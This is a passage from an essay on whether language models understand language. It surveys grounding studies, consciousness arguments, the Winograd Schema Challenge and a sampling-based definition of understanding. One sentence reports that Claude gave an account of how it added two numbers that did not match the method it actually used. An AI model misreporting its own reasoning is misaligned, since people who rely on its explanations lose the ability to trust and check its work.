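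This is close to Woodward's idea of understanding as knowing what would happen if things were different. By that standard, a blind person who can explain why stop signs need a fixed colour understands colour better than a sighted person who can only say that stop signs are red.

A language model might have the opposite profile, knowing many facts about colour but less about the reasons for them. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues tested this in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025) by asking blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and having many colours would be useful for only one object in each pair. Blind people's estimates correlated with sighted people's at 0.59, compared with 0.72 between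 sighted people. GPT-4's estimates correlated with each group's at 0.50. Both groups and GPT-4 gave more colours to the objects for which colour was useful.

The researchers also asked for reasons. A blind participant said a manual would need one colour "to be easy to find among other booklets". GPT-4 began a description with "Most I've seen", as if it were an eyewitness, and wording like this makes humanists distrust a model's fluency. But GPT-4 also gave a good reason for the fairy tale book being colourful, saying that illustrations make stories more engaging. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether it reasoned from the object's purpose or drew on its far larger store of text.

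There is similar evidence about pain, which has no external object to describe. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues reported on 12 people who had been largely unable to feel pain since birth but had learned most of what other people know about it. They could judge how painful an injury would be from a written description about as well as anyone else, and they could recognise pain in faces. But when they watched videos of accidents without any sign of how the victim reacted, they tended to underestimate pain that most people would recognise without trying.

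### Removing one sense and removing them all

These results refute the claim that nobody can reason well about colour or pain without the sensation. They don't show that the blind participants know what yellow looks like, which is the issue in Mary's case. A 2020 brain-scanning study by Xiaoying Wang and colleagues suggests that sighted people have two kinds of colour knowledge. One depends on a part of the brain involved in colour vision. The other, which people born blind also have, is in a region further forward.

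The results also don't show that a system could understand language without any experience. Blind people have bodies, friends and four other senses, and their own experience still affects their concepts. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a 2025 study, found that blind people were as likely as sighted people to gesture when conveying things they could handle, such as a banana, but less likely to do so for animals. Helen Keller learned language through touch. To test the claim properly, we would need someone like Mandelkern and Linzen's imaginary Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth.

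Language may nevertheless shape people's concepts more than humanists tend to assume. In *Learning about color from language*, Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) report that many people born blind associate colours with the same adjectives as sighted people do, such as red with "hot". In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lupyan et al. (2026) ask whether language helps to create human-like intelligence, whereas most researchers had thought of it as something an intelligent system learns to use.

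### How models rate smells, sounds and movements

A language model comes closer to Izzy than any person does. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared four models with people on about 4,400 words, using ratings that thousands of people had given in two earlier projects. Some rating scales covered general features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others covered the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or movement, such as how much they experience it with their hands or legs.

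The researchers then tested whether a model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of features on which they found no good evidence that the model did worse.

| Features | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models did best where direct experience seems to matter least, which is roughly what a humanist would predict. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models did worse on movement either because people write less about it than about colours and smells, or because knowledge of it depends more on having a body. However, only the two OpenAI models did clearly worse on movement than on the senses. Google's Gemini and PaLM did about equally badly on both.

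A model's knowledge of the senses is uneven, and we can't predict it just from knowing that the model has no sense organs. On touch, sight and the use of hands and arms, GPT-4 agreed with people better than they agreed with each other, while its worst result was for hearing. Harvard Magazine's *Studying ChatGPT Like a Psychologist* (2024) describes a 2023 paper in which Tom Griffiths and his colleagues found that GPT-4's judgements of similarity were closer to people's for colours than for tastes.

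Training on images might account for some of this unevenness. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly for features linked to vision, including touch and how easy something is to picture. How strongly a feature was linked to vision explained about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, and 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. But GPT-4 and Gemini were also newer than the models they replaced, and Xu and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of images.

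Researchers also disagree about whether GPT-4 learned from images. Xu and colleagues treat it as a model trained on text and images, while Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text. If GPT-4 did learn from images, its answers about fairy tale books don't show what a model can learn from language alone. Otherwise, images can't explain why it did better than GPT-3.5 on visual features. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the training to settle this.

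All these models date from 2023. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) report that newer ones do better on a similar task. They tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on ratings of 751 nouns, and the best came fairly close to people. They also asked the models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words, as people had done in two earlier experiments, and sorted the answers into types such as emotions, social situations and associations with other words.

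| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Correlation between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Rate nouns on 14 scales | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| List four properties of an abstract noun | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| List five properties of an abstract word | 0.33 | 0.91 |

When the models could answer freely, they listed more associated words and fewer emotions and bodily states than people did. Larger models were not reliably more like people. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have much of the relevant information but don't use it the way people do.

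This is the best recent evidence on the humanist side, because a person who thinks of "justice" apparently starts from memories and feelings that the model doesn't have. But a chatbot that has learned to avoid claiming experiences may also avoid listing them, whatever it knows. When Xu and colleagues asked models how far they experienced a word through the senses, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers had to ask about "human beings" instead. The people in the four-property experiment worked with German words, while the models received English translations. And the figure of 0.97 is for averages over groups of people, and one person's lists would probably match the average much less well.

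Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't refute every humanist's view, because the tests measure whether a model can predict what people report. Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, could predict what people report about color without ever having seen it.

### Experience as a teacher and as an ingredient

Experience might matter because we learn from it. Feeling rain, for example, might teach us that wet clothes are cold and heavy, but a book could teach us that too, perhaps less efficiently. Or having the experience might be part of understanding, in which case reading about rain could not replace feeling it for understanding the sentence "It's raining". The evidence from blindness and from the models' ratings bears only on the first possibility.

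Critics of the humanist view usually point out first that people understand many things they have never lived through. Historians understand the Black Death, and cancer specialists understand chemotherapy without having had it. Humanists answer that these people extrapolate from experiences they have had. A historian has been ill and afraid, and can imagine being much more so. This is a good answer, but in giving it humanists concede that we can understand something without having experienced that particular thing. They now claim only that some experience is necessary, and they have to say how much and what kind. A historian's experience of fear gives her some help in understanding the plague, but it is less clear how it helps her understand the way fleas carry the bacteria.

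Critics can also reply that functional understanding, or performing as well as an expert, by definition needs no feeling. Humanists can accept that and say they mean a different kind of understanding. Haugeland's supporters would also expect a system that doesn't care about the truth to fail eventually, for instance by inventing a court case and carrying on as though nothing were wrong. This version of the humanist view is a prediction about functional understanding, and it becomes weaker if models learn to check and correct their claims. Anyone who keeps the view however well the models perform is instead claiming that caring is part of understanding itself.

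### Could there be understanding without consciousness?

If feeling is part of understanding, a system without consciousness understands nothing. An example from the philosopher Galen Strawson makes the idea that feeling is part of understanding appealing. A French speaker and an English speaker who knows no French listen to the same news broadcast in French. They hear the same sounds but have very different experiences, and we would naturally describe the difference by saying that the French speaker has the experience of understanding.

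Wittgenstein argued that understanding cannot consist in the feeling of understanding. A pupil watching someone write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 might suddenly think "Now I can go on!" If he then writes 35, he felt that he understood but did not. If another pupil notices that the gaps are 4, 6, 8 and 10 and writes 41, we would say that she understood, even if she had no particular feeling.

A mathematician in dreamless sleep still understands calculus, although she isn't conscious of anything. Searle accounted for such cases by holding that an unconscious state is mental only if it is the sort of state that could become conscious, as her knowledge could when she woke up. On his view, a language model's internal states would be mental only if the model were capable of consciousness.

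Searle's view that understanding requires the capacity for consciousness is consistent, but it makes understanding depend on something unrelated to the subject being understood. Suppose two systems prove the same theorems, find the same mistakes in bad proofs and explain them equally well, but only one could ever be conscious. Searle would say that only the one that could be conscious understands mathematics, yet it is hard to see what the other has failed to grasp about prime numbers. The same verdict is much more plausible for grief, because part of understanding grief is knowing how it feels. So consciousness seems necessary for understanding some subjects but not others, unless someone can explain what feeling contributes to understanding a proof.

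The humanist can reply that this is a thin sense of "grasp", and that nothing is clear or surprising to a system without consciousness, so the proof means nothing to it. That is probably true of such a system. Whether we should therefore deny that it understands the proof seems to depend on which ordinary use of "understand" we care about, and the examples of Strawson's listeners and Wittgenstein's pupils suggest different answers.

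### Robots with sensors and needs

In 2019 Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed building robots with soft, vulnerable bodies that they must keep within safe limits, in the hope of giving them something like feelings. Suppose engineers build such a robot with a language model inside. It can touch, smell and move, it has to find its own power, and it can't be restored if it is badly damaged. Humanists would disagree about whether it understands anything, depending on which claim they hold.

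| What understanding requires | Would sensors and a working body be enough? | Would needs help? | Could a test decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily skill | Probably, for many skills | Dreyfus thought so | Yes |
| Something at stake | No | Yes, if they matter to the robot | Only in part |
| The sensations that words name | Only if it feels anything | Not by themselves | No |
| A shared form of life | No | Yes, if it shares enough of ours | Only in part |

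Dreyfus's claim is the easiest to test. If a robot can walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee as well as a person could, it has the skill, and we don't need to ask what it feels. If robots with bodies very unlike ours could do this, Dreyfus would be wrong that the skill requires a body like ours.

For Haugeland and Smith, the outcome must matter to the robot. Looking for a socket when its battery runs low isn't enough, because a robot vacuum cleaner does that. We can test for some signs that the outcome matters, such as whether the robot checks a convenient answer when it doesn't have to, or admits a mistake even when that puts it at a disadvantage. But its makers could have trained it to show those signs. Smith might accept reliable behaviour of this kind over many years, since he mainly cared whether a system holds itself answerable to the world. Haugeland wanted it to care what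 kind of being it is, and no behaviour would obviously prove that.

Whether something shares our form of life depends partly on us. A robot that had grown up in a family, kept promises and lost friends would share more of our life than a chatbot does, though it might never have been a child or expect to grow old. People who lived with it would gradually find out whether they and the robot could make sense of each other. This is a kind of test we also use with foreigners, but it has no pass mark, and two families might disagree about the same robot.

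If the claim about sensations means that the robot has to feel something, none of these tests can settle it. A sensor could measure the bitter compounds in coffee more accurately than a tongue, and the robot could describe the taste well, but we still wouldn't know whether coffee tasted of anything to it. In principle we have the same problem with our neighbours. We assume that coffee tastes much the same to them as it does to us, even if they are blind, because their tongues and brains are similar to ours. We don't have that reason with a robot, and better performance on the tests wouldn't replace it.

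## What evidence would each side accept?

Most experts who disagree about language models are arguing about something other than whether machines have experiences, which we may never find out. Some of them may hardly disagree about the models at all. The computer scientists Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, complain that the debate lacks a clear definition of "understanding". In their example, one person asserts that understanding requires a world model, another asserts that it doesn't, and the discussion has nowhere to go from there.

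### How much of the dispute is about a word?

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what a word means. In an example he takes from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it. He doesn't if it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left, because the squirrel turns with him. Once people distinguish these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

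Two people can have a verbal dispute even if neither has a definition in mind. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, insists that the whale is a fish but accepts that it has lungs and warm blood, so he and a biologist could agree about everything except what to call it. The same sentence can also start a verbal dispute between two people and a real one between two others. Cheryl Chen and Stratos Idreos may agree on every fact about the models, though she says that ChatGPT isn't embedded in the world and he is content for a model to find cures without knowing what a disease is.

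Chalmers's method is to ban the word and see what the two sides still disagree about. If we ban "understand", along with obvious substitutes such as "grasp", at least these questions remain:

1. Will a model that passes a hard exam also solve problems unlike those in its training, about as reliably as a person who passed?
2. Do internal states that match the subject produce most of its answers, or do shortcuts?
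3. When a model writes "coconut", does the word refer to coconuts?
4. Could running a program ever be enough to produce a thought about something?
5. Does the model feel anything?

LeCun disagrees with the *Nature* comment on the first question and with Ng on the second. Neither dispute is verbal, and researchers can test both. The third may still be partly verbal, because people also use "refer" in different ways. Bender could agree with Mandelkern and Linzen about how a model came to use the word "coconut" and still deny that this history is enough for meaning.

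If two people agree that Goldstein and Stanovsky's chatbot Z passes every language test and has no experiences, they would have nothing left to argue about.

Chalmers doesn't think we can always ignore disputes about words. Whether someone goes to prison can depend on what counts as murder, and calling an act torture changes how people judge it. The word "understand" has consequences too, since we tend to rely on someone who understands a subject.

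### Deciding whether to trust an answer

In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) take a pragmatic view of the word "understand". They argue that nobody can observe another person's mental states, and that we attribute them because this helps us predict what people do. If we see a woman running towards a bus stop, we assume she wants to catch the bus and expect her to wave at the driver, without needing to know anything about her neurons. People can treat a chatbot the same way, for example by saying that it has confused two things. Van Dijk and colleagues think physics is a better guide for landing a rover on Mars.

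On this view, we should ask when it is useful to assume that a model understands, instead of whether it "really" does. Van Dijk and colleagues add that scientists in particular may have reasons to avoid that assumption. A scientific description has to fit with other theories, including work that links mental states to brain activity, and a network's artificial neurons are only loosely like real ones.

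A sceptic can also use the pragmatic view, because an assumption is useful only if it leads to mostly correct predictions. Anyone who assumed that the models in the "potemkin" study understood as a person does would have expected them to apply the concepts they could define, and would often have been wrong. The view also underestimates how much we can observe. Feelings may be inaccessible from outside, but researchers have found internal states that represent a diagnosis and changed the model's answer by suppressing them.

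Queloz and Beckmann think some people can't avoid the question. They imagine a doctor who consults a model about a perplexing case, gets an intriguing diagnosis, and has to decide whether to trust it. If she takes the deflationary view and refuses to use words like "understand", a mathematical description of the model won't help her decide, because it applies equally to a correct diagnosis and a ludicrous one.

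She could look up the model's score on a medical benchmark, but a model can get 95 percent by using shortcuts. She could instead look at its record on similar cases. But which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which she is trying to identify.

That leaves the process behind the answer. She might want to know whether the model responds to what causes the disease, whether its diagnosis stays the same when the wording changes, or whether that diagnosis is consistent with its output about treatment. Philosophers have proposed each of these as part of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that once she separates pattern-matching that follows the structure of the disease from the kind that doesn't, she has reintroduced the concept of understanding under another name.

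A deflationist could reply that the doctor has reintroduced only a concept of reliability. A pilot trusts an altimeter because its mechanism responds to air pressure, but nobody says it understands altitude. Queloz and Beckmann could answer that the doctor needs much more than one correct reading, including answers about what would happen if the patient's condition changed. This is a good answer if the dispute is about functional understanding. But Bender could accept that the doctor needs a richer concept than reliability and still deny that the model means anything by "liver".

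The doctor also can't trace circuits during a consultation. Queloz and Beckmann suggest changing details that shouldn't matter and details that should, to see whether the model's answer changes only with the second kind. The doctor can do this in a few minutes, although the result will be weaker evidence than a trace.

### Which evidence would move each position?

The last four columns of the table show whether each kind of evidence would change a supporter's mind. An asterisk marks an entry inferred from a position's other claims.

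| Position | Counts for understanding | Counts against it | Exam scores | Altered questions | Internal mechanisms | A body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers are enough (Leyton-Brown and Shoham) | Good answers across a subject | A low average, or absurd answers | If the questions are a random sample | Yes | No | No* |
| It is useful to assume understanding (van Dijk and colleagues) | The assumption predicts behaviour | The assumption misleads people* | Partly* | Yes* | Partly* | No* |
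| Understanding needs a world model (LeCun) | Planning in unfamiliar situations | Failure outside the training data | Hardly* | Yes* | Yes* | No* |
| Understanding needs sound mechanisms (Queloz and Beckmann) | A mechanism that fits the subject controls the answer | An unsound mechanism controls it | Weakly | Weakly | Yes | No* |
| Form alone can't teach meaning (Bender and Koller) | Training that links words to what people mean | Training on text alone | No* | Only failures* | No* | If it links words to things* |
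| Understanding needs a brain's causal powers (Searle) | The same powers as a brain | Nothing but a running program | No | No* | Not if they only describe a program | No |
| Computers only simulate understanding (Feser) | Nothing a computer could do* | Being a computer program* | No | No* | No* | No* |
| Understanding needs lived experience (humanists) | A life in which things matter* | No body, needs or feelings* | No* | Rarely* | No* | Depends on the version* |

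In *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott describes "axiomatic rejection", the view that language models lack something necessary for understanding, so no test result could count in their favour. Feser holds this view. Searle takes the same position on anything that only runs a program, and Bender and Koller take it on models trained only on text. A humanist who requires sensations may accept that evidence is possible in principle, but nobody knows how to collect it.

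This doesn't make these positions wrong. No experiment could show that seven is even, and that isn't a flaw in arithmetic. But such a position depends entirely on its supporting argument, so someone who rejects Searle's third premise has no other reason to accept his conclusion.

Trott points out that if a language model by definition can't understand, then any comprehension test it passes must be a bad test, and perhaps we should stop using it on people too. A sceptic can avoid this conclusion by saying that the test is valid only for people, but then has to explain why, as critics of models' exam scores do.

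The opposite view, which Trott calls the "duck test", holds that a system probably understands if it behaves as though it does. Trott and his colleagues found that GPT-3 was approaching human performance on false-belief tasks, which ask where a person will look for an object after someone else has secretly moved it. This result is awkward for supporters of the duck test, who have to either say that GPT-3 had beliefs about other people's beliefs or explain how many more tests it would have to pass.

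Trott leans towards the duck test, as long as researchers use many different tests. He asks both sides to say in advance what would count as evidence, because otherwise sceptics can always demand something more. He credits Bender and Koller with giving examples of training that would at least partly satisfy them, and complains that Searle never made clear what would satisfy him.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

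In 2012, the computer scientists Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern tried to state in advance what evidence they would accept. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* proposed a replacement for Turing's test. They accepted Turing's view that typed behaviour can be enough to show thinking, and explicitly disagreed with Searle and Harnad. But they disliked that Turing's test requires a machine to pretend to be a person and lets it answer with jokes and evasions.

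Their test consists of pairs of sentences like these:

| Sentence | What is too big or too small? |
|---|---|
| The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big. | The trophy |
| The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small. | The suitcase |

Changing a single word reverses the answer. Levesque and colleagues thought this made the test "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge amount of text wouldn't help much. They claimed that a machine would have to work out what is going on to do better than guessing.

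For some years the test looked as hard as its designers had hoped. In a 2016 competition, the best program got 58 percent right, when guessing would get about half. According to the organisers' web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, nobody won a prize and the second round never took place.

Large language models soon did much better. Keshwani's notes, *Winograd and WinoGrande*, date the challenge's defeat to 2019, when several models scored above 90 percent. Mitchell reports in Quanta Magazine that GPT-3 scored nearly 90 percent in 2020, and that other models later reached about 97 percent on one set of these questions, about as well as people do.

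Researchers then found that many of the questions allowed shortcuts, such as the association between sports cars and speed. The Allen Institute for AI had already built a replacement, WinoGrande, with 44,000 sentences written by paid online workers. Its researchers removed any sentence that a simple program could solve too easily. Models that had matched people on the old questions did much worse on the new ones, but by 2021 the best scored close to 90 percent, compared with about 94 percent for people. Some of these models had first been trained on thousands of WinoGrande sentences.

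WinoGrande had a fault too. The filter removed sentences one at a time, so some of the remaining sentences were no longer paired. A model that always chooses the sports car over the mail truck, whichever word the sentence contains, gets one sentence in each pair right. It scores 50 percent on single sentences but zero if it must get both right. When researchers counted only complete pairs and required both answers to be correct, the models did much worse than people.

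### Moving the goalposts

Defenders of the models often accuse critics of moving the goalposts, and this looks like a clear case. Researchers proposed a test of understanding, and after machines passed it, sceptics said it hadn't measured understanding. If sceptics respond this way every time, passing a test can't change their minds.

Critics reply that the test was faulty, and they have good evidence. Levesque and colleagues, who designed the test, warned in their 2012 paper against the shortcut that others later found. They rejected the example "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" because people associate racecars with speed, and recommended replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. Questions that allowed this shortcut therefore broke a rule that the designers had published before any machine passed. Requiring both answers in a pair to be correct also fits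 their original idea that changing one word should change the answer.

Critics can fairly revise a test if they can identify a flaw and show that the flaw raised the score, but a machine's passing isn't enough evidence of a flaw. Most of the changes to the Winograd test meet this standard. But the designers had also claimed that a large amount of text wouldn't help machines much. They were wrong about that, and better questions don't correct the mistake.

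Mitchell's column ends by proposing to test whether machines have the basic ideas about space, time and objects that babies seem to start with. This is a good idea for a test, and she proposed it in advance. But the proposal is harder to defend because she also writes that a machine exposed only to language can't gain an understanding of the world. If she is right, a text-only model's passing would only show that this test was faulty too.

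### What changed Hinton's and Hofstadter's minds

Some experts have changed their minds, and their reasons show what evidence they were willing to accept. In 2023, soon after he left Google, Hinton said he had told people for years that it would be a long time before an AI could explain why a joke was funny, which he treated as a litmus test. Then Google's language model PaLM explained a joke he had made up. He had also believed that programs would have to become much more like the brain to become much more capable, and PaLM made him doubt that.

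This mainly changed Hinton's opinion of how capable the models were and how soon they might overtake us, since he had long thought that neural networks could learn what words mean. One joke is also fairly weak evidence of understanding. Because he invented it, the model is less likely to have memorised the explanation, but the joke may have resembled others that people had already explained online.

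Douglas Hofstadter's view shifted further. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and could do nothing but play chess. In 2022 he was still dismissive of language models, saying that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about. He reported that when GPT-3 was asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, it answered October 2016.

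A year later he said some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had believed deep thinking required loops, in which activity in a network feeds back on itself. Activity passes through a language model's layers in only one direction when it calculates its next token, and he said he would never have expected deep thinking from such a network. One could answer that the model does have a loop, because it reads each word it has written. That would save part of his theory, though he would still have been wrong about what such a system can do.

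Both men changed their minds after a certain kind of system did something they had expected it couldn't do, and neither needed to look inside the model. Their change of mind should carry little weight with Searle's followers, who never made such a prediction.

### Understanding as good answers across a subject

Hofstadter's question about the bridge would count heavily in the test that Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose. They think we should define understanding by how well someone answers questions, and that looking inside a system adds nothing useful. They point out that people always understand something in particular, such as arithmetic, magnetism or Buddhism. So they begin by defining a subject as a set of questions, the probability of asking each one, and a way of scoring each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 is for an absurd answer.

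A system then understands the subject if it meets two conditions:

average score ≥ passing grade

probability of an absurd answer ≤ a very low limit

They suggest 0.7 as a possible passing grade and 0.001 as a possible limit. They allow ordinary mistakes, and "I don't know" would score high as an answer to a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, but perhaps zero for 1 + 1. The questions must include natural rewordings, so a system that relied on one particular wording would do badly.

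This definition fits Mitchell's complaint that the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. It doesn't remove every disagreement, because someone still has to choose the questions and decide what counts as absurd. Subtracting the small kiwis might seem absurd to one examiner and careless to another. But both can write down how they will score answers before the test, which they can't do with the word "understand" alone.

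Nobody can ask every question about arithmetic, so Leyton-Brown and Shoham work out how much we can learn from a random sample. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability *p*. The chance that it gets *n* questions right in a row is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a model answers 300 random questions without an error, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 1 percent. With an error rate of 1 percent, the chance of 300 right answers in a row is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 0.049. As a rule of thumb, if a model answers *n* random questions without an error, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*.

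The same calculation works for absurd answers, but the limit is much lower, so the test is much longer. The costs below assume that a person checks each answer for $10, a figure Leyton-Brown and Shoham use.

| Rate to rule out | Questions without a single case | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | $300,000 |

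Checking the average score takes far fewer questions. A model that averages 0.9 on 100 random questions almost certainly has a true average above 0.8, well over the passing grade. Showing that a model fails also takes fewer questions. If one answer in a hundred is absurd, 1,000 questions are enough to show that the rate is above 1 in 2,000.

No person could sit a test of 30,000 questions, so by this standard nobody has ever shown that a student understands anything. When we accept a much shorter exam, we rely on what we already know about people. The authors agree that people couldn't take such a test, but they think explanations can make it shorter. If a student explains her method for multiplication, and we believe she will always use it, we needn't test her on thousands of other multiplications. If multiplications make up half the subject, we can use all the remaining questions to test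 the other half.

This works only if the explanation describes what the system does. When Claude explained how it added 36 and 59, it described a method it hadn't used. Leyton-Brown and Shoham recognize this problem and accept only a definite procedure, such as a computer program, as an explanation. If the model writes a program and a computer runs it to get the answer, we know which method produced that answer, although the model might write a different program next time.

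They concluded in 2024 that language models understood only very narrow subjects, such as the capitals of countries. They based this on examples of absurd answers, which they said were common, and not on a large random test of the kind they recommend. The models have improved a great deal since then, so finding out whether the conclusion still holds would require such a test.

### Why a fixed exam isn't a random sample

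A model's perfect score on a published 300-question exam doesn't establish that its error rate is below 1 percent. That conclusion would require questions drawn at random from the whole subject, independently of one another and of the model. Examiners instead choose questions that are convenient to mark and that separate good students from weak ones, and they leave out what every student knows. Three hundred versions of the kiwi problem wouldn't be a random sample of arithmetic either.

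Contamination makes this worse, and even a secret exam loses value if developers use it repeatedly. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of a model, each with a true error rate of 1 percent, and publishes the best result. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one version gets all 300 questions right is

1 − (1 − 0.049)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.63

A result that would be surprising from one version of a model is more likely than not to appear in the best of 20 versions. An examiner could avoid this by finalizing the model before drawing new questions, for example from those people ask in the following month.

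A random sample can still miss cases like the perplexing one the doctor faces. Suppose unusual cases make up one question in a thousand, and a model gets all of them wrong and everything else right. It has about a 74 percent chance of answering 300 random questions perfectly. She could ask for a test of only unusual cases, but she would still need to know which of them resemble her patient's. Leyton-Brown and Shoham may be right that looking inside a model would add nothing if we could ask it every question. But the doctor can't ask it every question, so evidence that the model had considered the right disease would help her decide about this patient.
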